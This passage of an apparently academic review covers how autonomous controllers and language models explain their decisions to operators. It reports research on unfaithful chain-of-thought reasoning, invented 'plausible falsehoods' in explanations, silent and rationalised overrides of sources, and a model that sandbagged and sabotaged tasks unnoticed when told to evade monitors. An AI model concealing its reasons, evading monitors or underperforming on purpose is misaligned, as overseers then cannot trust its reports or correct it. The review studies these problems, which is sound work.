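A defender of these methods can reply that an operator does not need the controller's true reasons if the description reliably predicts its behaviour. Langley and colleagues proposed prediction as a test of understanding, and people supervise one another on much the same basis. Cano Córdoba makes a version of this argument with a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80. The car is obeying the limit as it read it, but his method would find evidence of intentional speeding. He accepts this result because the car speeds systematically in such zones and poses the same danger to other road users as a car that speeds on purpose, and he calls the two functionally equivalent.

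The reply is convincing for routine supervision. If a tree correctly predicts that the video will return to the usual route when the load falls below 70 per cent, the operator can use it to plan the next hour, whatever happens inside the controller. A regulator deciding whether the misreading car may stay on the road also needs little more than the fact that it drives at 80 where the limit is 30.

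But the two cars are equivalent only in zones with a limit of 30. Where the limit is 50, the misreading car slows down and the deliberate speeder does not. The equivalence therefore depends on which situations have been examined, and the engineer may not know which are missing. The cars also need different repairs, since better cameras would fix only the one that misreads signs.

A further problem arises when the operator has information that the controller lacks. Suppose an engineer fitted the tree to queue lengths and left out the traffic forecast. On ordinary evenings the queue and the forecast rise together, so the tree predicts the controller's actions very well. On the evening of the cancelled football match, the queue stays short but the forecast is still high, so the controller moves the video when the tree predicted it would not. The tree also doesn't show the operator that the cause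 is a forecast she knows to be wrong.

Engineers who can run the controller in a simulator can fit several trees or graphs that agree equally well with the record of its behaviour, search for situations in which their predictions differ, and see which of them the controller matches. A customer who can only watch the controller has to wait for such a situation to occur.

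## Tests of whether language models state the reasons they acted on

Decision trees and policy graphs describe a controller in a small set of fixed phrases. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write more of it, can write explanations that read like an engineer's and can answer follow-up questions. In some systems, another module computes the reasons and the language model only puts them into words, so an engineer can check the text against those reasons. In others, the language model makes the decision itself and then explains it. These systems have no record of computed reasons, so researchers have to find out by experiment what affected the decision.

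### Putting computed reasons into words

Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, tested a language model that explains predictions about optical networks. Before an operator sets up a lightpath (a route for light through the fibre), a learned model uses 12 inputs, including path length and the number of fibre spans, to predict how many bits will arrive wrong. If the model rejects a path that seems acceptable under the usual engineering rules, the operator needs to know why. Software computed SHAP values for each prediction, and the language model, DeepSeek-R1, turned them into a short text.

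Rezaei and colleagues compared two prompts. The simple one gave only the score of each input. The structured one also gave the joint effects of pairs of inputs and explained how to read the scores. Two senior researchers rated explanations of 40 predictions in random order, without knowing which prompt had produced them. They judged 96.3 per cent correct with the simple prompt and 97.5 per cent with the structured one, a difference of one rating out of 80. The average usefulness score rose more, from 3.77 to 4.38 out of 5. Earlier work with ChatGPT 3.5 had reached only 65 per cent correctness, so most of the progress probably came from the better language model.

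"Correct" here means that the text matches the SHAP values. If those values assign importance to a queue sensor that the controller ignores, a correct explanation will repeat the mistake. The structured prompt also included a request for practical advice on reducing errors, which SHAP values do not contain, so the language model had to draw it from elsewhere. When an input's effect contradicted expert knowledge, the model was instructed to consult the joint effects and revise its conclusion. That is sensible if the joint effects do account for the surprise, but it could also lead the model to explain away a real anomaly.

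In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) asked five language models to explain 400 unfavourable decisions in credit, employment and education, using the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. They then compared each explanation with those values. GPT-4o-mini gave the direction of influence correctly for 71.2 per cent of inputs, the lowest share, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 98.6 per cent, the highest.

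In 86 per cent of these errors, the text presented a factor that favoured the person as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In one data set, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, yet GPT-4o-mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. When all three factors favoured a student whom the predictor had marked as likely to fail, two Mistral AI models invented weaknesses, such as past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class.

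This kind of error is particularly bad because operators tend to ask about decisions that look odd. If faulty training had led the network controller to treat a long queue on the usual route as a reason to keep the video there, the attribution would have the opposite sign from the one expected. If the narrator wrote the expected sign instead, the operator would lose the only clue to the fault.

Engineers can catch many of these errors automatically. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one program extracts the rank, direction and value of each input from a draft and reports which are wrong. Another then looks up the correct entries in the SHAP table and returns corrections. This check can't verify a sentence about why an input matters, because the table contains no mechanisms. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation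 Generation* (2026), which covers energy systems, also gives the narrator scores for how reliable the attribution is, so the explanation can include a warning if the attribution itself is doubtful.

A follow-up paper, *Human-Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026), used a language model as the judge. Four experts rated 40 explanations, and the team chose the judge whose ratings agreed best with the experts' ratings. The judge then scored 100 explanations from each of seven models. Most models came close to full marks for correctness, while usefulness scores varied more. But the 40 explanations all came from DeepSeek-R1. If hardly any of them were wrong, a judge that marked every explanation correct would have agreed with the experts just as well.

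A language model that puts a given answer into words can only be as accurate as that answer. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) computes how demand on a grid would have to change for an idle generator to run as usual, and proposes a dialogue interface as a next step. A language model in that interface would have an exact answer to put into words, which seems the safest way to use a language model.

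### When the language model makes the decision

*LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (2026) describes a language model that analyses a mobile network, explains what it found and recommends new settings, with an operator approving every change. On a real test network, the system dealt with phones that kept switching back and forth between two cells. The trial showed that the whole process works, but not that the explanations gave the actual grounds for the recommendations. Operators rely partly on those explanations when deciding whether to approve a change.

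Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A BDI agent chooses using its stored beliefs and goals, but a language model may choose for reasons that its chain of thought omits, even though the text resembles a BDI agent's log. The model can also cite a factor that made no difference, or reach its answer before writing the justification. Zuppiroli and colleagues had GPT-4o fill in beliefs and intentions for imaginary agents, so their work could not reveal any of these faults.

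The standard test is to add a cue to the prompt and see whether the written reasoning mentions it. In the network example, an engineer gives the model the evening's measurements and asks which route the video should take. It chooses the usual route. She asks again with one extra line, which notes that the previous shift preferred the southern route, and it now chooses the southern one. If the reasoning discusses queues and delays but not the note, it has left out something that changed the answer. The faithfulness rate is

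(changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue) / (all answers that the cue changed).

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They put biasing features into prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer credited to an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning.

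In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. They added six types of hint to two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. By Young's account, when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so an operator cannot treat length as a sign of faithfulness. When further reinforcement learning led the models to use hints more often to earn reward, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

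### How much the rate depends on the test

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and similar hints, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not noticeably more faithful.

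A second procedure searched the reasoning for keywords and passed the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The two procedures sometimes gave very different rates:

| What the hint contained | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
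| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion probably arises because the two procedures count different things. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Reasoning can mention the professor, present the answer as worked out independently and still arrive at the professor's choice. Whether the reasoning relied on the hint is the right question for an operator, though it is harder to judge. The two hints with the lowest rates also resemble a record of a controller's own last decision and the view of a senior engineer, both of which it would often meet at work.

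DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 per cent in this study, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate also varies with where and how the cue is delivered, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026). A model's rate therefore means little without the procedure used to measure it, and comparisons between models within one study are more informative.

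The test can also wrongly mark an explanation as unfaithful. Young counted an answer as influenced if it changed to the option in the hint. A model whose answers vary between two options might have made the same change without the hint, and an explanation that omits the hint would then be accurate.

Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer that a user reads. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young infers that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may leave it out simply because they are short and concentrate on the subject of the question. In either case, an operator who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

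Whether a model mentions a cue may also depend on the kind of cue. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. This may matter for controllers, because most of the information they receive is presumably meant to help.

### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue

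Researchers have found similar failures in ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that a model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", and give separate reasoning for each answer. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, even if each looks sensible alone. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses such contradictions to detect unfaithfulness, and finds that models trained to reason at length do better but still sometimes fail. An engineer could check a network controller in the same way by asking it to compare the same two routes in both orders.

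*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests a different kind of faithfulness, whether a model keeps to a source text when the task requires it. With opposing sources, 65.1 per cent of Claude Sonnet's chains of thought included an argument that the source was misinformation, after which the model departed from it. The paper calls this a rationalised override. GPT-4o's main failure was a silent override, in which the reasoning discussed the document's structure without mentioning the departure. DeepSeek-V3's reasoning was faithful in 81.3 per cent of cases.

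The paper describes the rationalised kind as the danger, because someone who reads it without the original instruction sees only responsible-looking reasoning. But an operator normally knows the instruction, for example to follow the company's procedure for moving traffic, so an open argument against it would alert her. The silent kind would give her no such warning.

### The monitorability of GPT-6 Astra

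Even an incomplete chain of thought can reveal that something is wrong. Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed.

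OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, OpenAI's technical safety report, as describing a decrease in its standard monitorability evaluations too, so the decline is not limited to models told to hide. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's chief scientist as "deeply worried" by the trend. He and other OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

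Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes the model's internal activity through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation without writing out the steps. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety researchers feared other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. A network company that uses the chain of thought as its record of decisions could lose that record when the vendor upgrades the model.

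Good monitorability would answer only some of the operator's questions, because a monitor looks for signs of sabotage or deception. If the model moved the video because of a mistaken forecast, the monitor would find no sign of either, but the operator would still want the explanation to include the forecast. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Checking statements against internal activity

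One such technique is to change a model's internal activity and see whether its statements change to match. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told a model that they might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. On some trials they added the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and on control trials they added nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the injection and named the concept. It reported the injection before its own output could have given it a clue. Some other models also succeeded, but less often.

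*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) counts a response as a failure if the model denies any injected thought but says that it is having its usual thoughts about the injected word. This rule is sensible because an injected concept can make a model talk about that concept without any awareness of the injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) concludes that the ability to detect an injection does not depend on its content. If a model can detect a disturbance without identifying it, its report could serve as an alarm but would be a poor source of reasons. The experiments also test whether a model can report a planted concept, which is simpler than reporting which of many natural influences decided an action.

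Developers can also train a model to explain itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of example explanations. The models learned to describe what their internal features encode, how parts of their internal activity affect one another, and how particular words in the input influence the output, and they could then answer some new questions of these types. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This is some reason for operators to question the controller itself rather than an outside program. But the example explanations came from existing interpretability techniques, so a model trained this way would also learn the errors those techniques make.

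The most detailed evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, who worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for the part of a model's internal activity that it can put into words. Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, computes

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*)),

where *h* is the activity at one layer and *J* is the average effect of a small change in *h* on the final layer, measured over 1,000 prompts. *W* turns the result into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest scores belong to words that the activity makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later.

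In one experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". Over 14 categories, they repeated this with three kinds of pattern and counted how often the new item reached the model's five most likely answers:

| Pattern exchanged | Success | Failure |
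|---|---|---|
| Lens pattern for the word | 88% | 12% |
| Part of the full concept that lens patterns can reproduce | 59% | 41% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 95% |

The part that worked in 59 per cent of trials accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the concept's internal representation, so the model's reports depend on a small share of its activity. The model was naming a concept that was active at the time, whereas the operator asks why it chose a route some minutes ago, so this does not show that 88 per cent of its explanations are faithful.

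In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage about past events and asked it to predict the next word. It continued in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. The model had used the tense in both cases, but only the question about timing brought it into the reportable part of the model's activity. A factor could similarly influence a routing decision and be missing from the explanation without any attempt to conceal it. The model's control over this part of its activity was also imperfect. When they told it to ignore a concept, the concept appeared less often than when they told it to concentrate on it, but more often than when they didn't mention it.

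Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens approximates the reportable activity and covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, a word or fragment of a word in the model's vocabulary. Its basic version would probably not cover "southern route".

An outside program can read a model's internal activity without asking the model anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin on probes, which are small classifiers that read this activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, their probes predicted whether it would use a planted hint as accurately as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. A probe could warn an operator about a bad influence, but only one that an engineer already knew to train it for. Results with broader interpretability tools are less encouraging. In the tests reported in *Would this change your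 answer?*, they gave no improvement on the small model Qwen3-8B, even with its reasoning switched on.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Researchers who defend the chain of thought argue that a model cannot easily leave out steps it needs. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies for the point that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. OpenAI's findings on Astra fit this view. The company has seen no sign that the model hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and it suggests that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

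The cue tests do little to refute this argument. The cue supplies an answer, which a model can copy without needing written steps, and the defenders would expect the written reasoning to be unreliable in that case.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, however, cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that a model may keep writing out reasoning long after its answer is settled. They call such reasoning "performative". The considerations it lists seem to lead to the conclusion, although they came after it. Together with the plausible falsehoods that narrators produce, this supports the view that models often write explanations that fit what the reader expects.

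Both positions can be right about different tasks, and even about different sentences in one explanation. A language model probably has to write down intermediate figures to work out the load on a dozen routes after several moves, so an operator can treat those figures as good evidence of the calculation. But the model may have favoured the southern route because of the previous shift's note, and used the arithmetic only to check that the route had room. The explanation would then omit the reason she asked for, even though the arithmetic was necessary and correct. If the choice is simple enough for the model to make without writing anything, she has less reason to trust any part of the explanation.

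Engineers can test which parts of the written reasoning mattered by changing them. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and added mistakes to them, and Young reports that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also injects errors and measures their effect on what the model writes next. For a recorded network decision, an engineer could change the forecast load in the reasoning from 90 per cent to 40 and let the model continue. If it switches to the usual route, the forecast figure mattered. If it still chooses the southern route, she would need to read the next few lines before drawing a conclusion, because the model may have corrected the figure from the prompt.

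## Controlled experiments with people who supervise autonomous systems

To learn whether an explanation helps operators, researchers must have people supervise a real or simulated system and vary the explanations they receive. Engineers can check that an explanation is faithful without participants. Most participants so far have been students and other lay people. A few experiments used licensed nuclear operators or air traffic controllers, and explanations did not always help them.

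### What the experiments measure

Task performance is how accurately and quickly people do their job, for example how soon a crew notices a fault. Situation awareness is how well they know what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. Workload is the mental effort the job takes, which researchers estimate from questionnaires or eye movements. Trust is usually measured by asking people to rate statements such as "I trust the autonomous system". Reliance is what people do with the system's advice.

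Reliance must be measured carefully, because a single accuracy figure can hide it. Suppose the network controller proposes 100 route changes, of which 85 are right and 15 are wrong, and an operator must accept or reject each one.

| Operator | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 85 of 85 | 0 of 15 | 85 |
| Checks each proposal | 76 of 85 | 9 of 15 | 85 |

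An experiment must include some wrong advice to distinguish operators who check the system's advice from those who accept it without checking. If all the advice is right, both groups score the same, even though only those who check would catch a mistake. Researchers call accepting wrong advice misuse, or over-reliance, and rejecting right advice disuse.

The example also shows why trust alone is a poor measure. If an explanation made the checking operator trust the controller completely, she would behave like the operator who accepts everything. Her trust rating would rise and her total would stay at 85, but she would miss nine errors that she used to catch.

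Trust ratings also partly reflect the person who gives them. Winikoff found that participants' general trust in technology correlated with their trust in a pancake-making robot (0.52) and a search-and-rescue drone (0.38), both of which they had only read about.

Self-reports of situation awareness have a similar weakness. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed a study that measured awareness with two standard instruments. One showed an improvement, but the other, a self-rating scale called SART, did not. The reviewers suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

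### Full, contrastive and missing explanations

The robot and the drone come from Winikoff's experiment on the contrastive explanations that his algorithm computes from a goal-plan tree. He recruited adults online and analysed 104 of the 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who failed at least one of two attention checks, and another 27 whose answers to a short question about trust did not match their answers to a longer set. The second exclusion is debatable because trust was one of the outcomes, and a person whose trust changed from one scenario to the next could have looked inconsistent.

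Each participant received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, with about 35 people in each group after the exclusions. They read three scenarios about the robot and three about the drone. The median ratings of trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| System | Contrastive explanation | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
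| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The paper is inconsistent about which of the two medians for full explanations belongs to which system, but the ranking is the same either way. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both systems, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation.

Participants also judged whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, people given a full explanation were significantly less confident that it had than people given no explanation. Contrastive explanations did better than full ones on this measure in two other scenarios, but on perceived understanding in only one. The finding on understanding is weak, because six tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have roughly a one-in-four chance of producing at least one such result by luck.

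It seems odd that a true and complete explanation would make a sensible action look worse. Winikoff speculates that the full explanations were too long or complex. That may be right, but people who read them were no more likely than readers of the short explanations to think the level of detail was wrong, and they did not rate the explanations' quality lower.

The drone's result has another possible cause. In two scenarios the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation cited "a task to guide the first responder", which the contrastive explanations left out. A reader who noticed the mismatch would have had good reason to trust the drone less. The effect is probably small, because belief in the drone's correctness did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in those scenarios. The mismatch also cannot explain the result with the robot.

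At the end, Winikoff showed everyone both explanations for each scenario and asked which they preferred:

| Action | Content of the contrastive explanation | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixes the batter by hand | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | It has a spatula | Full |
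| Drone with a low battery flies to a charging station | It was not yet at the station | Full |
| Drone hands over the supplies | It is with the responder and holds the supplies, which are still undelivered | No clear preference |
| Drone flies towards the depot | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | No clear preference |

An explanation can leave out the useful fact when the software picks the wrong foil, meaning the alternative it compares with the robot's action. Winikoff's program explained why the robot used the spatula instead of tossing the pancake in the air. If a participant was wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, they needed to know that the first side was ready, which the program left out because of the foil it used.

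The charging station example seems to have the same problem, though Winikoff discusses only the spatula. The drone had agreed to guide a responder but then flew off to recharge. Most people would presumably ask why it flew off instead of guiding the responder, and the answer is that its battery was low. But the contrastive explanation compared flying to the station with charging there, so it never mentioned the low battery. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil, which would avoid both failures. A network operator who asks about the usual route is already naming the foil.

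The robot and the drone always acted sensibly, so more trust in them was appropriate. The experiment cannot show whether the contrastive explanations would also have raised trust in a system that had made a mistake.

### What an agent is doing, why, and what it expects

A larger group of experiments concerns displays that stay on screen while a person works. Many use the SAT model of Chen and colleagues, which Barnes and colleagues describe as Endsley's model of human situation awareness adapted to the agent's point of view. The three levels of SAT are the agent's plan, its reasoning and the outcomes it expects.

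In one task, participants defended a military base with unmanned land, sea and air vehicles. An agent proposed plans that took account of the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and the participant had to choose the best one. Researchers varied how many of the three levels the display included. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, participants accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones when the display included more levels, and a similar experiment replicated this. The effect on response time was less clear. One study with several unmanned vehicles found that people responded more slowly when they had more information, and another found little difference.

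Barnes and colleagues add that people's trust stayed the same or rose even when the displays showed that the agent's picture of the world was wrong. They infer that people value an imperfect agent whose limits they can see. This trust is more useful than trust that comes from never hearing about errors.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, are much more critical. They point out that different research teams put different information at the same level of the model, and that some displays repeated information across levels. Performance did not always improve from one level to the next, and the effects on situation awareness were small or absent. They also call for a control group without such a display. Skraaning and Jamieson had already found mixed results with nuclear crews, so they were not neutral, but their objections are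 fair.

It is also hard to tell whether *reasons* help, because all 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed compared less information with more. A display at Level 3 of the SAT model normally includes the reasoning from Level 2 as well as a forecast, so if people do better with it, the forecast alone may have helped them. A designer with room for only one line of text on the operator's screen could not tell from such a result whether to show the reason or the forecast.

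### Choosing a vehicle when the advice may be wrong

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) asked 142 students to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. The automated system was sometimes wrong, and the display could reveal its errors. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, and the weights given to these factors differed by mission. Traffic and other conditions on a vehicle's path could change its figures for these factors.

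Everyone worked with recommendations for half of the missions and without them for the other half. The students also fell into three groups by how much of the system's reasoning they saw:

- *No additional information*: only the map, the weights and the vehicles' basic figures.
- *Medium*: a bar chart of the final score that the system had calculated for each vehicle, corresponding roughly to Level 2 of the SAT model.
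- *High*: the same chart with a symbol for every condition that the system had taken into account and the amount it had added or subtracted, corresponding roughly to Level 3.

The system recommended the wrong vehicle on 17.5 per cent of missions because it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect. Students in the high-information group could spot an omitted condition from a missing symbol, while those in the medium group saw only a bar of the wrong height. On some other missions, the system made an error too small to change its recommendation. This was a clever addition because students had to judge whether an error mattered instead of rejecting the advice whenever they saw one.

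When students received recommendations, those who also saw the additional information chose the right vehicle on 91 per cent of missions. Those who did not see it managed about 85 per cent, judging from the averages that Gegoff and colleagues report. Accepting every recommendation would have given the right choice 82.5 per cent of the time. The additional information therefore helped students catch errors. To average 91 per cent, those who saw it must have rejected nearly half or more of the wrong recommendations, but they may still have accepted about half.

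Gegoff and colleagues expected the information to help most when there was no recommendation, but it made no significant difference in that condition. However, a statistical test found no significant evidence that recommendations changed the information's effect, so the results do not establish that such information works only alongside a recommendation.

The medium and high groups show why trust ratings can mislead. Students who saw how the system had calculated its scores trusted it more (an average of 2.57 out of 5, against 2.14), rated their workload lower, and reached correct decisions in 15.7 seconds instead of 19.9. But they did not choose the right vehicle significantly more often, and they were no better at judging whether the system's figures were accurate. If Gegoff and colleagues had measured only trust, the high-information display would have looked safer than the medium one,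 although its proven performance advantage was speed.

People may also check less once they have a recommendation. The students judged the accuracy of the system's figures correctly 94 per cent of the time without recommendations and 93 per cent with them, a statistically significant but tiny difference. After every mission, they had to say whether the figures were accurate and then learned whether they were right. Few operators get such regular practice, so the difference may be larger in a control room.

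Other experiments give mixed results on over-reliance. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that people usually use advice more accurately when it is more transparent, but that some studies found no benefit, or found less accurate use because people became more inclined to agree. Agreement is not always careless, since a busy operator may deliberately skip some checks to keep her workload manageable (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021, *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*).

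Two obvious remedies have not worked well. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, showed some participants the system's confidence in each piece of advice, which should have warned them when the advice was likely to be wrong. Showing confidence did not make their decisions more accurate, although greater transparency did. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let people choose how much information to see, but their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed setting.

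### Air traffic controllers with their own solutions

Experienced air traffic controllers have firm habits, and MAHALO, a European project on machine learning for air traffic control, examined what happens when a system's advice departs from them. The project's *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* labels an AI according to whether its advice matches the controller's own preference and whether she can see the reason for it. If the advice matches, the AI is "perfect" when she can see the reason and "confusing" when she cannot. If the advice does not match, the AI is "peculiar" when she can see the reason and "stupid" when she cannot. On this view, explanation should matter most when the advice differs from what the controller would have chosen.

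Westin, Borst and colleagues report an experiment with 34 working air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, and analyse the data from 32 of them. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, each between two aircraft converging at the same altitude. Several weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that proposed a heading change for one of the aircraft. Each proposal matched the controller's own habits, matched the group's habits, or was an optimised solution that ignored both.

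The display had three versions. The simplest showed only the proposed heading. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The third also added a sentence about the solution, including the target separation between the aircraft. Every controller worked with all nine combinations of advice and display, in two traffic scenarios.

The type of advice often affected whether controllers agreed with it and how much they changed it. The display had no significant overall effect on any measure, and the trend was slightly negative, the opposite of what Westin and colleagues had expected.

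Westin and colleagues think the extra detail let controllers see exactly where the system's preference differed from their own. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, controllers whose usual separation was close to the system's typically left it unchanged, while those whose usual separation was further away changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. Similar differences appeared elsewhere, but not consistently, and each group had only seven or nine people. The researchers also divided the controllers this way after noticing a pattern in the data, so the difference is better treated as a hypothesis than as a result.

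If the hypothesis is right, lower acceptance is not a failure of the explanation. A controller who learns that the system aims for a tighter separation than she likes, and adjusts it, has understood the advice and used her judgement. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that explanations should aim for informed decisions rather than more agreement. However, this experiment cannot distinguish between them. Its advice differed from controllers' preferences, but the researchers did not include deliberately wrong advice, so no rejection could count as correct.

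The controllers may also have needed little further explanation. In one Swedish scenario, with the simplest display, the middle half of the controllers rated their understanding of both the personal and the optimised advice between 5 and 6 out of 6. An experienced controller can often see from the positions of two aircraft why one of them should turn right. She may not know why the system prefers that turn to the one she had in mind, and none of the three displays was designed to explain this. Westin and colleagues suggest that the next step is for the system to explain why its solution is better than the one the operator prefers. This would be a contrastive explanation, with the operator's plan as the foil.

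### Nuclear crews and hidden automation

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Two concerned automatic functions, such as controllers and protective systems, that act on individual parts of the plant and can change the state of a pump or valve without the crew noticing. The third concerned a single automatic program that carried out whole procedures, including a cold start-up of the plant.

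For the functions that acted on individual components, the researchers displayed automatic activity next to the affected component and added messages about what the automation was doing. According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, crews found the task less complex, responded faster to faults, and did better at detecting deviations and reaching their goals. In one of these experiments, messages identifying the failed equipment did not improve the crews' ratings of their own situation awareness. In the other, the messages also gave the cause of the failure, and the ratings rose. The cause of a failure is different from a reason in the automation's plan, but it was what a crew needed to deal with a faulty component.

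For the plant-wide program, the crews got separate displays showing which step it was executing, any alerts, and its past and present activities. They reported no difference in workload or awareness and did no better at reaching goals. They detected fewer process deviations and checked the system's information less often than crews without the displays.

This looks like an unusual form of over-reliance, since no one had to accept or reject any advice. A crew watching the program's account of its progress may have spent less time watching the plant. The location of the displays probably contributed, because an indicator beside a valve draws the crew's attention to the valve, while a separate screen about the program draws it elsewhere. Skraaning and colleagues cite a simulator experiment from this work as evidence that showing operators an automatic system's inner workings can overload them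 and distract them from their main task. Since the kind of automation and the kind of display changed together, the experiments cannot show which mattered more.

This is also a concern for the network operator, because a panel that describes every decision of the controller might make her less likely to notice a queue that the controller has misread.

### Why the results conflict

In their review, van de Merwe and colleagues selected 17 experiments from 1,714 search results published up to January 2021. They conclude that transparency is a promising way to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it. The evidence is weaker for people who only watch. That role describes the nuclear crews fairly well, because they had much less to do while the program ran the start-up.

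Only two of the experiments in the review found an increase in workload, while the rest found no change or a decrease. In one of the two, participants had more text to read and reported more physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the reading. These results do not support the common worry that any explanation will burden the operator, although most of these tasks were simpler than working in a control room during a difficult shift.

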